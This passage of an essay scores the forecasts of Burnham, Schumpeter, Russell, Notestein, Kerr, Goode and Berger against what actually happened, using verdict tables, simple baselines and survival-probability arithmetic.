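|---|---|---|---|
| Germany wins, and Germany and Japan remain the great powers of their regions | 1940 | Germany had just conquered France | Both surrendered in 1945 |
| Germany does not attack the Soviet Union before Britain falls | 1940 to early 1941 | The two countries had a pact | Germany attacked in June 1941 |
| The Soviet Union breaks apart | Late 1941 | German troops were close to Moscow | Soviet troops took Berlin in 1945 |
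| The Soviet Union helps Japan to avoid total defeat | Early 1944 | The two countries had signed a new treaty | The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in 1945 |
| The Soviet Union conquers all of Europe and Asia | Winter of 1944–45 | Soviet armies were advancing fast | Soviet power stopped in central Europe |

Orwell concluded that Burnham's predictions had failed wherever anyone could check them. At each point, he wrote, Burnham was predicting "a continuation of the thing that is happening". Within five years Burnham had predicted that Germany would dominate Russia and that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell blamed a worship of power that made whoever was winning look invincible. He thought the same habit led people to expect change too fast, because they forgot how much of each era survives into the next.

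The dates strongly support Orwell's description of the pattern, but his explanation is harder to check. Burnham may have admired power, but people who don't can also give too much weight to recent news. Orwell suspected that in 1940 intelligent people in England were more likely than others to expect a German victory, though he cited no poll.

Simple baselines also extend trends, and they often beat clever theories. Burnham went wrong by extending very short trends. He relied on a few months of German conquest in 1940, whereas decades of census tables recorded Americans' move to the suburbs. A longer record would have included Napoleon, who also dominated the continent until a coalition beat him.

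Byrne's *Samuel Francis, George Orwell, the Bureaucratic Elite, and Power* describes Burnham's 1944 reply to an earlier column by Orwell. Burnham admitted that he had not foreseen the war between Germany and the Soviet Union, but said he had called totalitarianism only "probable", never "unavoidable". He did allow in the book that a coalition might overthrow Hitler's Germany, though he said this would change only the name and leaders of one super-state. But he also wrote that England "cannot conceivably hope to conquer the European continent", whatever allies it found outside Europe. If six events are each probable, most of them should normally happen. None of Burnham's six did, although several depended on the same German victory.

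Orwell called the theory itself "extremely plausible" as an account of what was happening, and described capitalism as "now obviously doomed". He made an exception of the United States, but doubted that American faith in free markets would survive the next great slump. When he wrote in 1946, Britain's Labour government had just begun to nationalise industry, so he was arguably projecting current events into the future, much as Burnham had in 1940.

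Orwell did better on the Soviet Union, which he said would either become democratic or perish, and which ended in 1991. But he set no date, and he also warned that Soviet policy could only lead to atomic war if it did not change.

### What survives of Burnham

Orwell had judged Burnham's map more favourably in *You and the Atom Bomb*, in October 1945. He wrote that it "has turned out to be correct", with Russia in place of Germany as master of Europe and Asia, and China in place of Japan in the east. Burnham had said that names might change, but he had also said that Russia would split in two, so Orwell's corrected map is a new forecast. By 1968 there were two superpowers, and China was on bad terms with both.

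Burnham's map also left no room for small sovereign states, and he doubted that colonies could win more than nominal independence. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 126 in 1968. Many of the new states were weak, and the Soviet Union controlled much of eastern Europe, but the number of states making their own laws had grown, whereas Burnham expected only a few to remain. The verdict is "wrong". Burnham was right about two smaller things, that Britain would lose its empire and that nobody would establish a world state. His three industrial areas also recovered and by the 1970s were again the main centres of advanced manufacturing outside the communist countries.

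The claim about managers also fails, though less completely. Communist states owned their industry in 1968, but party leaders gave the managers their orders. Western European governments took over coal mines, railways and power stations but left most other industry in private hands. Even Nazi Germany was a doubtful example. According to *The New Elite*, the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy objected at the time that German industrialists were making at least as much profit under Hitler as before the Depression.

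Burnham's claim that ownership was separating from control has held up. Berle and Means had classed 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as under management control. The economist Robert Larner repeated the exercise for 1963 and got 84 per cent. Burnham deserves only limited credit for this, since the trend was in print nine years before his book. He also wrongly expected that owners who stopped managing would soon stop being owners. Shareholders could still hire managers, pay them partly in shares and, especially from the 1980s, sell the company without the managers' consent. Founders still control some of the largest technology companies.

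Burnham's remarks on officials have kept him in print. He said that agencies were taking over lawmaking from Congress, and federal agencies did go on to issue many binding rules. Conservatives of several kinds still use his work to argue against unaccountable experts, according to *Flawed Prophet* in the Claremont Review of Books. The commentator Richard Hanania complains that such readers notice all the managers around them and forget the confident predictions that failed. That seems fair, since having many managers is much weaker evidence for Burnham's theory than being ruled by them would be.

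Karl Popper worried in 1945 that people who predicted "managerialism" might help to bring it about. Burnham's book may have had the opposite effect. Byrne places it among the works that Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Peter Drucker were answering when they defended free economies in the 1940s. Even if it did provoke resistance, that would not excuse the failed forecast, because Burnham had not made it depend on people failing to resist.

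### Schumpeter and the end of the entrepreneur

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter asked whether capitalism could survive and answered, "No. I do not think it can." His reasoning was almost the opposite of Burnham's, since he thought capitalism worked extremely well and would be destroyed by its success.

Schumpeter saw capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new products and new kinds of firm keep wiping out old ones. He thought this process made ordinary people richer over time. He remarked that Queen Elizabeth I already had silk stockings, and that the achievement of capitalism was to put them within reach of factory girls. He credited large firms with much of this progress, so he had little patience with economists who wanted industry to consist of many small competitors.

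The entrepreneur's job in this system is to introduce something new despite habit and resistance. Schumpeter argued that large firms were turning that job into office work. Teams of trained specialists would produce improvements on demand, customers would get used to novelty, and the entrepreneur would have nothing left to do. The class of business owners, which had always renewed itself by taking in successful entrepreneurs, would then lose its income and its function.

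Capitalism would also lose its supporters. McCraw, in *The Creative Destroyer*, sets out this part of the argument in seventeen steps. Big companies ruin small proprietors, who would otherwise have defended private property. Shareholders are less attached to their shares than a man is to his own workshop. People living under capitalism learn to question the purpose of everything, and eventually of capitalism itself. Capitalism also funds the education of intellectuals who dislike it and have no practical responsibilities, and provides newspapers for them to write in. Couples start to weigh the burdens of having children and have fewer, so business families stop building for their heirs. Politicians and officials grow more hostile, until owners can no longer function and socialism takes over.

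Schumpeter was partly right about research. Company laboratories came to dominate it, and US government surveys show that firms with at least 25,000 employees still accounted for about 70 per cent of industrial research spending in 1981. But invention was less routine than he expected. In 1958, John Jewkes and two colleagues traced the origins of about sixty important twentieth-century inventions and credited more than half to individuals working outside company laboratories.

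The claim that entrepreneurs would lose their function is wrong if scored in 2000, although a scorer in 1965 might have called it right. The later date seems reasonable for a theory about the direction of a whole economic system. Apple and Genentech, two small firms founded in 1976, helped create the personal computer and biotechnology industries. By the end of the 1990s, the largest firms' share of American industrial research had fallen to about 40 per cent.

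Schumpeter's prediction about socialism is harder to pin down. McCraw judges that he failed as a prophet, just as Schumpeter had said Marx did, but also suggests that his famous "No" to the question of whether capitalism could survive may have been a way to get the reader's attention. On the same page, Schumpeter warned that an analyst can only identify tendencies and say "what would happen if they continued to act" with nothing else intruding. Elsewhere in the book he treated a century as a short run. Schumpeter published his qualification with the forecast, whereas Marx's defenders appealed to tendencies after the stricter reading of Marx had run into trouble. Schumpeter's qualification therefore has to count, and the verdict is "too vague to decide".

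Several of the steps Schumpeter predicted came true but did not lead where he expected. Birth rates fell below replacement level across most of the rich world from the 1970s, universities filled with critics of capitalism, and small proprietors became a smaller share of the workforce. But from the 1980s, governments sold many of the industries they had nationalised. Schumpeter seems to have seen the pressures on capitalism quite clearly but underestimated how long a system can last under them.

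### Russell's three outcomes

Russell began writing about the bomb within days of Hiroshima. *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, a volume of his collected papers, finds much of his later position in an article from August 1945, including an argument for forcing the world to accept a single government. He also correctly predicted that the United States would not hand its atomic secrets to an international body. He thought a war over uranium was almost inevitable, but none happened.

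Bertrand Russell made his best-known forecast in "The Future of Mankind", an essay that UnHerd dates to 1950. He wrote that, unless something "unforeseeable" happened first, there would be one of three outcomes by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

Russell argued that states with no authority above them sooner or later go to war, and that scientists keep making weapons more destructive. If both things continue, some future war will destroy civilisation or kill everyone. The only way to prevent this is to take the weapons away from the separate states, which requires a government over all of them. Russell was sure that the world could not go on as it was, but he did not claim to know which of these three outcomes would occur.

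In 2000 there were nearly 200 sovereign states, several of them with nuclear weapons, and no country had used one in war since 1945. A forecast that little would change in this respect would have been right.

The verdict on Russell is "wrong", despite his exception for something "unforeseeable". If any surprise counted, the forecast could never fail, and Orwell had described the actual outcome, a fourth possibility, five years before Russell left it off his list. In his 1945 article, Orwell thought the great powers would most likely agree tacitly never to use the bomb against one another, and would live in a "peace that is no peace". He based this on the cost of the weapon. A bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world into barbarism, but only three or four countries could afford to build this one. Orwell was wrong, however, to think it would leave them ruling over new slave empires.

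### Why forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score

"Wrong" here means only that none of the three outcomes had occurred by 2000. It does not mean that the danger was small.

If the chance of a civilisation-ending war is *r* in every year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰.

| Risk each year | Chance of fifty years without catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
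| 1 per cent | 60.5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 95.1 per cent |

To be 95 per cent sure of catastrophe within fifty years, someone would need to believe the risk was roughly 6 per cent a year. A reader in 1950 who thought 6 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely to be the true figure should, after fifty years without catastrophe, give the higher figure a probability of 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.605), or about 7 per cent. Those fifty years are therefore strong evidence against near-certain catastrophe. But a reader who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should still give the higher figure a probability of 39 per cent. Fifty years without catastrophe does little to distinguish those two rates, although at 1 per cent a year civilisation has about a two-in-five chance of ending within that time.

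Even this arithmetic may overstate how much we can learn from survival. If a war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would have been left to mark Russell's forecast right. Any forecast of human extinction, whether by nuclear war or AI takeover, will look wrong to everyone able to check it. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence about the risk. Others compare it to surviving a firing squad, which gives the prisoner good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The second view seems more persuasive, but the question is still disputed. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction in general, because a smaller nuclear war would have left plenty of witnesses, and none has happened.

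Near misses give some further evidence about the risk of nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A reader could conclude that the world depended on one man's judgement, though a sceptic could reply that no missiles were launched and that other people would also have had to make mistakes before any were. Incidents like this make it hard to believe that the risk was negligible, but nobody can use them to calculate a probability that everyone would accept.

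Warnings like Russell's may have helped to prevent the disaster. He said he wanted to use a talk in 1954 to ask mankind to "turn back from universal suicide before it is too late", according to *Man's Peril, 1954–55* (2019). The talk led to a manifesto that he issued with Albert Einstein and other scientists in 1955, and then to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Participants had some influence on the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

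So people did act on the warning, but this doesn't change the verdict, because they did not do what Russell had said was necessary. Governments kept their weapons and their sovereignty and relied on deterrence, treaties and, from 1963, a teletype link between Moscow and Washington. Russell did not think the danger had passed. In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, he still considered it almost certain that the next serious war would exterminate humanity. No such war has happened, so that prediction remains untested.

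### Omissions and verdicts

Burnham's most serious omission was the long boom after 1945, when western economies combined private ownership with very low unemployment. He had thought capitalism could no longer do this. Schumpeter's theory allowed for the boom but not for governments selling state industries back to private investors. Both men wrote before Hiroshima and left out nuclear weapons, which may be the main reason the great powers did not fight the wars Burnham expected.

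None of the three theories included the peaceful end of a superpower. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) makes the same criticism of Orwell's 1945 article, which doesn't cover what happens when a super-state collapses. Burnham expected Russia to break up, but decades too early and under German and Japanese pressure. Russell had not allowed for the Cold War ending with one side dissolving itself and the weapons unused.

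| Claim, with the date used for scoring | Kind | Simple baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham: managers replace owners as the ruling class, through state ownership of major industry (1968) | Power | Private owners keep most industry outside the Soviet Union | Wrong |
| Burnham: three super-states around Germany, Japan and the United States replace smaller sovereign states (1968) | End-state | The world keeps many sovereign states | Wrong |
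| Burnham: Germany wins the war (1945) | Event | Germany keeps what it held in 1940 | Wrong, like the baseline |
| Schumpeter: research in large firms makes innovation routine (1980) | Mechanism | Company laboratories go on growing | Partly right |
| Schumpeter: entrepreneurs lose their function (2000) | Power | New firms go on creating new industries | Wrong |
| Schumpeter: socialism replaces capitalism (no date) | End-state | Most industry stays in private hands | Too vague to decide |
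| Russell: human extinction, barbarism or a single world government (2000) | End-state | Armed sovereign states continue without a nuclear war | Wrong |

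## The forecast that industrial societies would become alike, 1945 to 1975

James Burnham had treated Stalin's Russia, Hitler's Germany and Roosevelt's America as stages of the same change. His predictions failed, but a milder version of the idea, which scholars call the convergence thesis, shaped western social science for the next thirty years. According to the encyclopedia article *Convergence Theories*, the core claim is that countries at similar levels of economic development grow more alike in their work, classes, families, schools and welfare systems.

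The forecast rested on what industrial technology requires. A steel mill needs engineers, electricians and clerks whether it is in Ohio or the Urals, so a country that wants steel has to train them, and its schools end up teaching much the same subjects as schools in other industrial countries. People move to cities for the jobs. They can't easily bring grandparents and cousins, and employers who hire for skill care little about family connections, so elders lose authority over the young. Couples have fewer children because children in school cost money instead of earning it. Sick people go to a doctor before a priest. Eventually even the government has to change, because it depends on millions of educated specialists who expect a say.

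People still choose whether to industrialize. The sociologist Goldthorpe (1992), in *The Theory of Industrialism and the Irish Case*, describes a "demonstration effect", in which people in poor countries see what industry has done for rich ones and opt for it too. After that, the choice begins to limit what else they can do, as in Kranzberg's image of a corridor behind an open door.

"Becoming alike" is ambiguous, though. Suppose women in one country have six children on average and women in another have four. If the averages fall to four and two, both countries have moved in the predicted direction, but the gap between them is as wide as before. The sociologist Alex Inkeles called this parallel change and distinguished it from true convergence, in which the gap closes. A forecaster may also predict a specific level, such as three children per woman, and get it wrong. Direction, level and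 full convergence should therefore be judged separately.

The thesis also assumed that poor countries would develop, and many did not. *The Emergence of Three Human Development Clubs* compares countries by income, health and schooling. In 1960 they formed two groups, one rich and one poor. By 2000 about half of the poor countries had moved up into a middle group, while the rest remained near their 1960 levels. The fairest test of the thesis is whether the countries that did develop became alike.

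### Notestein and the population of 2000

In 1945 Frank Notestein, director of the Office of Population Research at Princeton, published an account of what demographers now call the demographic transition. In a farming society without modern medicine, birth and death rates are both high, so the population hardly grows. Better food, sanitation and medicine then lower the death rate. The birth rate stays high for a generation or more because the customs that favour large families change more slowly than medicine does, a delay close to Ogburn's cultural lag. Eventually the birth rate falls too, as parents in industrial cities find that children are expensive and that most of them survive.

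The lag matters because population growth is the birth rate minus the death rate. With 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every thousand people, a population grows by 0.2 per cent a year. If deaths fall to 15 and births stay at 40, it grows by 2.5 per cent a year and doubles in 28 years. Growth stops once births also fall to 15.

Notestein forecast that the world's population would grow from about 2.2 billion in 1945 to 3.3 billion in 2000. It passed six billion in October 1999, according to the Population Reference Bureau (2000). It had already reached 3.2 billion by 1963, according to a population history from the physicians' organisation IPPNW (2023), so it passed Notestein's figure about 35 years early. He also expected North America to have 176 million people in 2000, but it had more than 310 million.

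His world figure was almost exactly what the old trend implied. The population had grown from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to 2.2 billion in 1945, or about 0.7 per cent a year. Another 55 years at that rate gives

2.2 × 1.007⁵⁵ ≈ 3.2 billion.

Actual population growth averaged about 1.9 per cent a year, mainly because death rates in poor countries fell long before those countries industrialised. Indian life expectancy rose from about 32 years in the 1940s to about 63 in 2000, when most Indians still worked on farms. Vaccines, antibiotics and DDT caused much of this increase, and governments could import them without industrialising first. Technology therefore accounts for a large share of the fall in deaths, much more than industrialisation does.

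Forecasters in 1963 made the opposite mistake. They expected the population to double again before 2000, to about 6.4 billion, which was nearly right, and then to double once more early in the twenty-first century. That second doubling will almost certainly never happen, because growth began to slow at the end of the 1960s. Notestein's theory explained the slowdown they missed, although it had produced a poor population forecast.

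*Global Family Change* (Pesando, Castro and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on the direction of change. It combines 293 household surveys of about 3.5 million people in 84 low- and middle-income countries between 1985 and 2016, and compares family patterns with the Human Development Index, a United Nations score for income, health and schooling. A ten-point increase in the index, on a hundred-point scale, was associated with a drop in births of 0.65 standard deviations, or a little under one child per woman. Births tracked development more closely than any other measure of family life in the study.

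But the same study found little sign that countries' birth rates grew more similar as they developed. The paper's review of earlier work dates the first conclusive evidence of worldwide convergence to after the mid-1990s, about two decades after the average birth rate began to fall. This is weaker evidence against Notestein than it appears, because when births fall in some countries before others, the gap has to widen before it can close, even if his theory is correct. *Educational boundaries explain strength and variation in global fertility convergence* (Wu and Pesando, 2024) used 65 years of data from 146 countries and did find strong convergence as education spread, mostly among richer countries. Sub-Saharan Africa was converging most slowly, if at all.

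Education probably matters more to birth rates than industry does. Wu and Pesando found stronger convergence with university education than with primary schooling, and when they counted people who finished a level of schooling rather than people who only attended. Bangladeshi women had nearly seven children each around 1970 and about three in 2000, while most people still lived in villages and the government ran a large family planning programme. French couples began to have smaller families in the late eighteenth century, before France had much industry. Births did fall in industrial countries, as Notestein predicted, but they also fell in some countries that had not yet industrialised much.

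### Kerr and the logic of industrialism

Clark Kerr, an economist and president of the University of California, wrote *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960) with John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers. They were answering Marxists, who equated industrial society with capitalism. They argued that industry has its own logic, which shapes communist and capitalist countries alike. Industry requires specialised occupations, constant retraining, more formal education, large cities and an active government. They expected employers, unions and officials to settle their differences under a "web of rules", and open industrial conflict to fade. Daniel Bell's theory of post-industrial society later extended this kind of argument from factories to offices.

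Scholars disagree about how much convergence the book predicted. Goldthorpe takes it to mean that all industrial societies move towards one pure type. *Convergence Theories* points out that the last chapter is titled "Pluralistic Industrialism" and gives lasting reasons for difference, including national institutions, culture and when a country industrialised. These qualifications count in the forecast's favour because Kerr and his co-authors published them with it, but many readers relied on the stronger version.

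Schooling did become more alike. Inkeles and Larry Sirowy compared the education systems of 73 rich and poor countries on thirty features. They found marked convergence on fourteen, moderate convergence on four, divergence on only one, and varied or mixed results on the other eleven. Industry's need for skills may explain part of this. Inkeles and Sirowy also credited international bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, through which governments picked up each other's ideas and standards.

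The evidence on work is less favourable. Donald Treiman found that people in some sixty countries ranked occupations by prestige in much the same order, but this was true even in the least developed countries, so industry can't be the whole cause. Oil refineries use similar equipment everywhere, yet when Duncan Gallie compared refinery workers in Britain and France, he found consistent differences in their attitudes to authority.

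Goldthorpe tested the theory on Ireland, which he called a kind of "naturally occurring experiment". Between the 1950s and the 1970s, Ireland went from a country of farmers, small proprietors and craftsmen to one where most people earned a wage or salary, and the state kept good records throughout. Irish governments had also absorbed the theory through the OECD and the World Bank. They expanded the schools to supply industry with skills and to stop wasting the talents of poorer children.

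Ireland came close to its goal of secondary education for all, but enrolments grew barely faster than they had since the 1920s, so extending the old trend would have predicted the result. Children from poorer families gained slightly because schools turned fewer pupils away. Class mattered as much as before wherever selection remained, as in entry to higher education.

The theory also predicted that ability would replace family background in deciding who got which job. Testing this requires distinguishing absolute chances from relative ones. When a country adds office jobs, labourers' sons and lawyers' sons both become more likely to get one, but the lawyers' sons may keep the same lead. In Ireland, absolute mobility changed a great deal as farm work shrank. But relative chances hardly changed across the generations of men in a 1973 survey, and a 1987 survey showed no consistent shift towards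 more equal chances.

Goldthorpe argued that the theory shows why an industrial economy would benefit from choosing the ablest people, but not why well-off parents would let it happen. If jobs depend on education, these parents can buy more of it for their children, and if that isn't enough, they still have property and connections. The argument is convincing, and it applies to other theories that treat a society's need for something as a sufficient reason to expect it. However, in 1989 Harry Ganzeboom, Ruud Luijkx and Treiman reported a slow worldwide trend towards openness. Goldthorpe doubted that their national figures were comparable. He also noted that, on those figures, many countries at an early stage of industrialisation were more open than advanced ones.

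Ireland also shows how a country can avoid what Notestein's theory says it must do. For a hundred years births comfortably exceeded deaths, yet the population did not grow because so many people left for Britain and America. Emigration relieved the pressure to have smaller families and so delayed the expected fall in births. Goldthorpe criticizes Kerr for treating each country as though it developed alone.

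Ireland built the institutions that Kerr had in mind, but strikes did not decline. By the end of the 1960s the country was in crisis, with frequent disputes and wages rising to keep up with prices. A series of national wage agreements began in 1970, followed by two broader national understandings. Employers and unions returned to local bargaining in the 1980s. Much of western Europe also had waves of strikes between 1968 and the late 1970s.

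Strikes did decline later. Britain lost about 29 million working days to disputes in 1979 and half a million in 2000. But this happened as unions lost members, unemployment rose and governments restricted strikes, so the web of rules that Kerr expected to bring peace was weakening at the time. Sweden and Austria did combine strong unions with long periods of calm, which suggests that Kerr's mechanism can work in some places. The forecast looks right if judged only by the number of strikes in 2000, but it was wrong as a general account of why conflict fades.

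The political prediction did better. Kerr expected communist and capitalist countries to become more alike, with more planning in the west and more freedom in the east. Spain, Portugal, Greece, South Korea and Taiwan all became democracies after fast industrial growth, and the communist governments of eastern Europe and the Soviet Union fell between 1989 and 1991. Goldthorpe notes that Talcott Parsons, another member of the school, had expressly predicted in 1964 that state socialism would end, a rare success for a grand theorist.

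However, the movement came almost entirely from one side, and more by collapse than by gradual reform. China is also a large exception, because it adopted markets and became the world's biggest manufacturer but kept its one-party state. In 1992 Goldthorpe also questioned whether industry needs pluralist politics at all. Several liberal economists had argued that free societies breed organised interest groups, which protect their members against the market and slow growth. If they were right, democracy may be worth having for other reasons, but it doesn't follow from the needs of industry. The forecast was partly right about politics.

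### Goode and the married couple

In *World Revolution and Family Patterns* (1963), the sociologist William Goode gathered data from 50 countries and predicted that industrialisation would bring the "conjugal family" to all of them. In such a family, the tie between husband and wife is strong, while ties to parents, cousins and clan are weak. The couple can move to wherever the husband finds work. Young people choose their own partners because they earn their own wages and no longer depend on land their elders control.

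Goode's forecasts were least accurate for the countries he knew best. Andrew Cherlin reassessed Goode's book after half a century in *Goode's World Revolution and Family Patterns* (2012). Pesando reports Cherlin's findings and adds later work in *Rethinking and Revising Goode's Contribution to Global Family Change*.

| What Goode expected in the West | What happened over the next fifty years |
|---|---|
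| Fewer births outside marriage | They became common; the American share rose from 5 per cent in 1960 to 41 per cent in 2010 |
| Little change in the age at marriage | The median rose by seven to eight years |
| About three children per woman | Most countries fell below 2.1, the number that keeps a population steady |
| Wives at home with the children | Women overtook men in college degrees and entered well-paid professions |
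| No rise in divorce | By 1980 about half of American marriages were likely to end in divorce |

In most of these predictions Goode expected little to change, so the simple baseline of assuming no change failed too. The baseline depends on how far back the forecaster looks. American births had been falling and divorces rising for about a century before the war, and the 1950s, with their early marriages and large families, interrupted those trends. Cherlin thinks Goode's biggest mistake may have been failing to see that he was writing in an unusually uniform period between two more varied ones. Burnham had made a similar error when he extrapolated from a few months of German victories.

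Outside the West, the prediction about elders held up better. Arranged marriage declined steeply in East Asia as the region grew rich. Spouses became more equal in parts of the Middle East and North Africa, and child marriage declined in sub-Saharan Africa. In India, parents still play a large part in choosing their children's partners, but the children have more say than before. Family life changed in the predicted direction nearly everywhere, although polygamy remains common in parts of Africa, and a study of fifteen developing countries found no clear decline in households where parents live with grown children.

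The 84-country surveys allow a stricter test of whether families became alike. Pesando and colleagues measured how closely each of eighteen indicators was linked to development, and whether countries became more alike as they developed. Women's ages at first sex, marriage and birth were closely linked to development and converged across countries. Couples' decision-making was also linked to development, with husbands in more developed countries less often deciding alone on their wives' health care, visits and household purchases, but differences between countries persisted. The prevalence of marriage was only weakly linked to development, and countries grew further apart. Pesando and colleagues call this pattern "persistent diversity with development". Their study leaves out China and all the rich countries, but Cherlin's results for the West are similar. In 2010 more than half of French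 babies had unmarried mothers, compared with about 2 per cent in Japan.

It is hard to say how much of the change technology caused, partly because governments and broadcasters also contributed. Pesando attributes the decline of parental control in China more to the socialist state than to industry. Ideas about romantic love and equal partnership have also spread in societies with little industry. Pesando also cites a study which found that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas with access to televised soap operas. Television is also a technology, but it does not affect families in the way Goode described.

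The contraceptive pill may help explain why birth rates fell in rich countries. American regulators approved it in 1960, and it probably helped women postpone marriage and train for professions. But Japan's birth rate had dropped below replacement level by the mid-1970s, and Japan did not approve the pill as a contraceptive until 1999.

Goode later dropped the convergence claim. In a 1993 book on divorce, he predicted that divorce would keep rising for a time and that, as divorce became easier, it would become more common among the poor than among the rich. The second prediction held up well, but it can't be credited to the 1963 book, which came out thirty years earlier.

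### Berger and the last believers

Sociologists had long expected modern life to weaken religion. In 1968 Peter Berger told the New York Times that by the twenty-first century believers would probably survive "only in small sects, huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture". *Sociologist got it wrong; religion is on the uptick* reprints his prediction.

Peter Berger withdrew his forecast of secularisation before the date he had set for it. In *Secularism in retreat* (1996), he wrote that the whole body of secularisation theory from the 1950s and 1960s, including his own, was "essentially mistaken". He pointed to the Islamic revival, which was strong among educated people in modern cities, and to the forty to fifty million evangelical Protestants in Latin America, most of them converts. Churches that had tried to adapt to secular taste were shrinking, while strict ones were growing.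 He allowed two exceptions, Western Europe and an international class of people with western-style higher education. In 1998 he called his earlier view the "one big mistake" of his career (*Late scholar Peter Berger admitted 'big mistake' as sociologist of religion*, The Christian Century, 2017).

The forecast of 1968 was badly wrong. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, 76 per cent of the world's people still identified with a religion in 2020. About two-thirds of the people who identified with none lived in China, whose government promotes atheism. Outside China, only about one person in ten identified with none.

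Some defenders of secularisation theory replied that it had only ever concerned institutions, such as the power of bishops over schools and governments. In *Secularization, R.I.P*, Stark rejects this as a change of subject. He quotes predictions by writers from eighteenth-century freethinkers to Berger, who clearly meant that ordinary people would stop believing. Stark is right about that, so the theory should be judged on its original prediction.

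Stark also denied that religious participation in Europe had demonstrably declined over the long term. He cited medieval preachers who complained of empty churches, and surveys of old parish churches that were far too small for the local population. Preachers' complaints don't measure attendance, and even if medieval attendance was low, it could have risen before the nineteenth century and fallen since. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of the fall in European participation to the nineteenth century.

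Their study, the most ambitious recent test of the direction of change, used Pew surveys from 111 countries between 2008 and 2023 to compare people under 40 with people over 40. They expected younger people to give up the most demanding parts of religion first, so that they would stop attending services, then stop regarding religion as very important, and finally stop calling themselves members. The age gaps broadly fit this order. In Senegal, a very religious country, younger adults differed from older ones only in attendance. In Denmark, one of the most secular, the difference was overwhelmingly in membership.

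For each measure they fitted an S-shaped curve. Leaving out the control variables, the simplest version is

*share of people* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*a*(*s* − *b*))),

where *s* is how secular the country is, *a* is the steepness of the fall, and *b* is the point at which half the people still qualify. Among the under-40s, attendance reached this halfway point first, importance 0.38 units later on the secularity scale, and membership 1.35 units after attendance. This ordering proves less than the age gaps do. Across the 111 countries an average of 40 per cent attended weekly and 88 per cent claimed a religion, so attendance was bound to fall below half first.

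Repeated surveys of the same countries are a better test, but they are scarce. Only seventeen countries had at least five rounds between 1981 and 2022. Most roughly followed the sequence, but South Africa became more religious on all three measures. Stolz and colleagues estimate from these forty years that the whole decline takes about 250 years. They assume that every country moves at the same average pace and that no war or revolution interrupts the decline, and they acknowledge that this could prove wrong.

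The exceptions are substantial. Hackett (2025), one of the study's authors, leaves Israel and 16 post-communist countries out of his summary chart, which covers the other 94. In Russia, Serbia and Georgia, younger people are about as religious as their elders. Stolz and colleagues suggest that communist governments suppressed religion and that nationalism then revived it, hiding a longer decline. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. They also treat the Islamic and Pentecostal revivals as temporary parts of the same process, which makes it hard to say what kind of revival would count against their theory.

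Even so, Berger's retraction now looks too sweeping. Between 2010 and 2020 the share of people with no religion rose by at least five points in 35 countries and fell by that much in none. It rose by 13 points in the United States, which Berger had contrasted with secular Europe, and by 16 or 17 in Australia, Chile and Uruguay. He was writing in 1996, after two decades of religious revival, and may have given them too much weight, as he had earlier done with the mood of the 1960s. He had changed his position again by the time of the Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Peter Berger, Professor Emeritus at Boston University* (2015), in which he said that a simple choice between "religious" and "secular" explains too little.

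The share of the world's people with no religious affiliation barely changed between 2010 and 2020, rising from 23 to 24 per cent. People in religious countries have more children, so the world could become more religious for some decades even if each country becomes less so. The forecast that religion would decline was "partly right" about the direction, because religion often declines as countries develop, but revolutions, states and national conflicts can stop the decline for a generation or longer.

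How much technology contributed to the decline of religion is still unknown. Medicine and welfare payments may have replaced some of the comforts that religion used to offer, but Stolz and colleagues say that researchers have yet to separate the causes. For most of the twentieth century, Americans had at least as much modern technology as Europeans and were considerably more religious, so technology alone can't explain the difference.

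### Omissions and verdicts

Goode's largest omission was cohabitation, which became an ordinary way to live in much of Europe and the Americas. Like many others at the time, he also failed to foresee that births would fall below replacement level and stay there. Notestein partly anticipated this when he described western countries as in "incipient decline", although he then failed to foresee the baby boom. Textbook versions of Notestein's theory often ended with births and deaths in balance, but South Korea, one of the clearest cases of rapid industrialisation, had about 0.7 children per woman in 2023.

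Kerr's theory allowed for communist countries becoming freer, but not for the sudden collapse of the Soviet Union. Berger's 1968 forecast did not allow for a religious revolution in a fast-modernising country, such as Iran's in 1979. Under the clerical government that followed, the average number of children per woman fell from more than six in the early 1980s to about two in 2000. Notestein would have expected this fall, but under the convergence thesis, small families and secular government were supposed to develop together.

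| Claim, with the date used for scoring | Kind | Simple baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notestein, direction: births follow deaths down in countries that industrialise (2000) | Mechanism | Birth rates in poor countries stay high | Right |
| Notestein, level: a world population of 3.3 billion (2000) | Trend | Growth at the 1900–1945 rate, giving 3.2 billion | Wrong, like the baseline |
| Notestein, full convergence: every country reaches similar low birth rates (no date) | End-state | The gaps of 1945 persist | Too vague to decide |
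| Kerr, direction: schooling and occupations grow alike, and family background counts for less (2000) | Mechanism | Enrolments keep growing and class advantages persist | Partly right |
| Kerr, direction: joint rules make industrial conflict fade (2000) | Mechanism | Unions and employers fight as often as in 1960 | Wrong |
| Kerr, full convergence: the politics of industrial countries grow alike (2000) | End-state | Communist and capitalist states keep their own systems | Partly right |
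| Goode, direction: kin lose control over marriage (2010) | Power | Elders keep the control they had in 1963 | Right |
| Goode, level: western couples keep having about three children, with wives at home (2010) | Trend | The families of 1963 continue | Wrong, like the baseline |
| Goode, full convergence: the conjugal family becomes standard everywhere (2010) | End-state | Family systems stay different | Wrong |
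| Berger, direction: modernisation makes people less religious (2020) | Mechanism | People stay as religious as in 1968 | Partly right |
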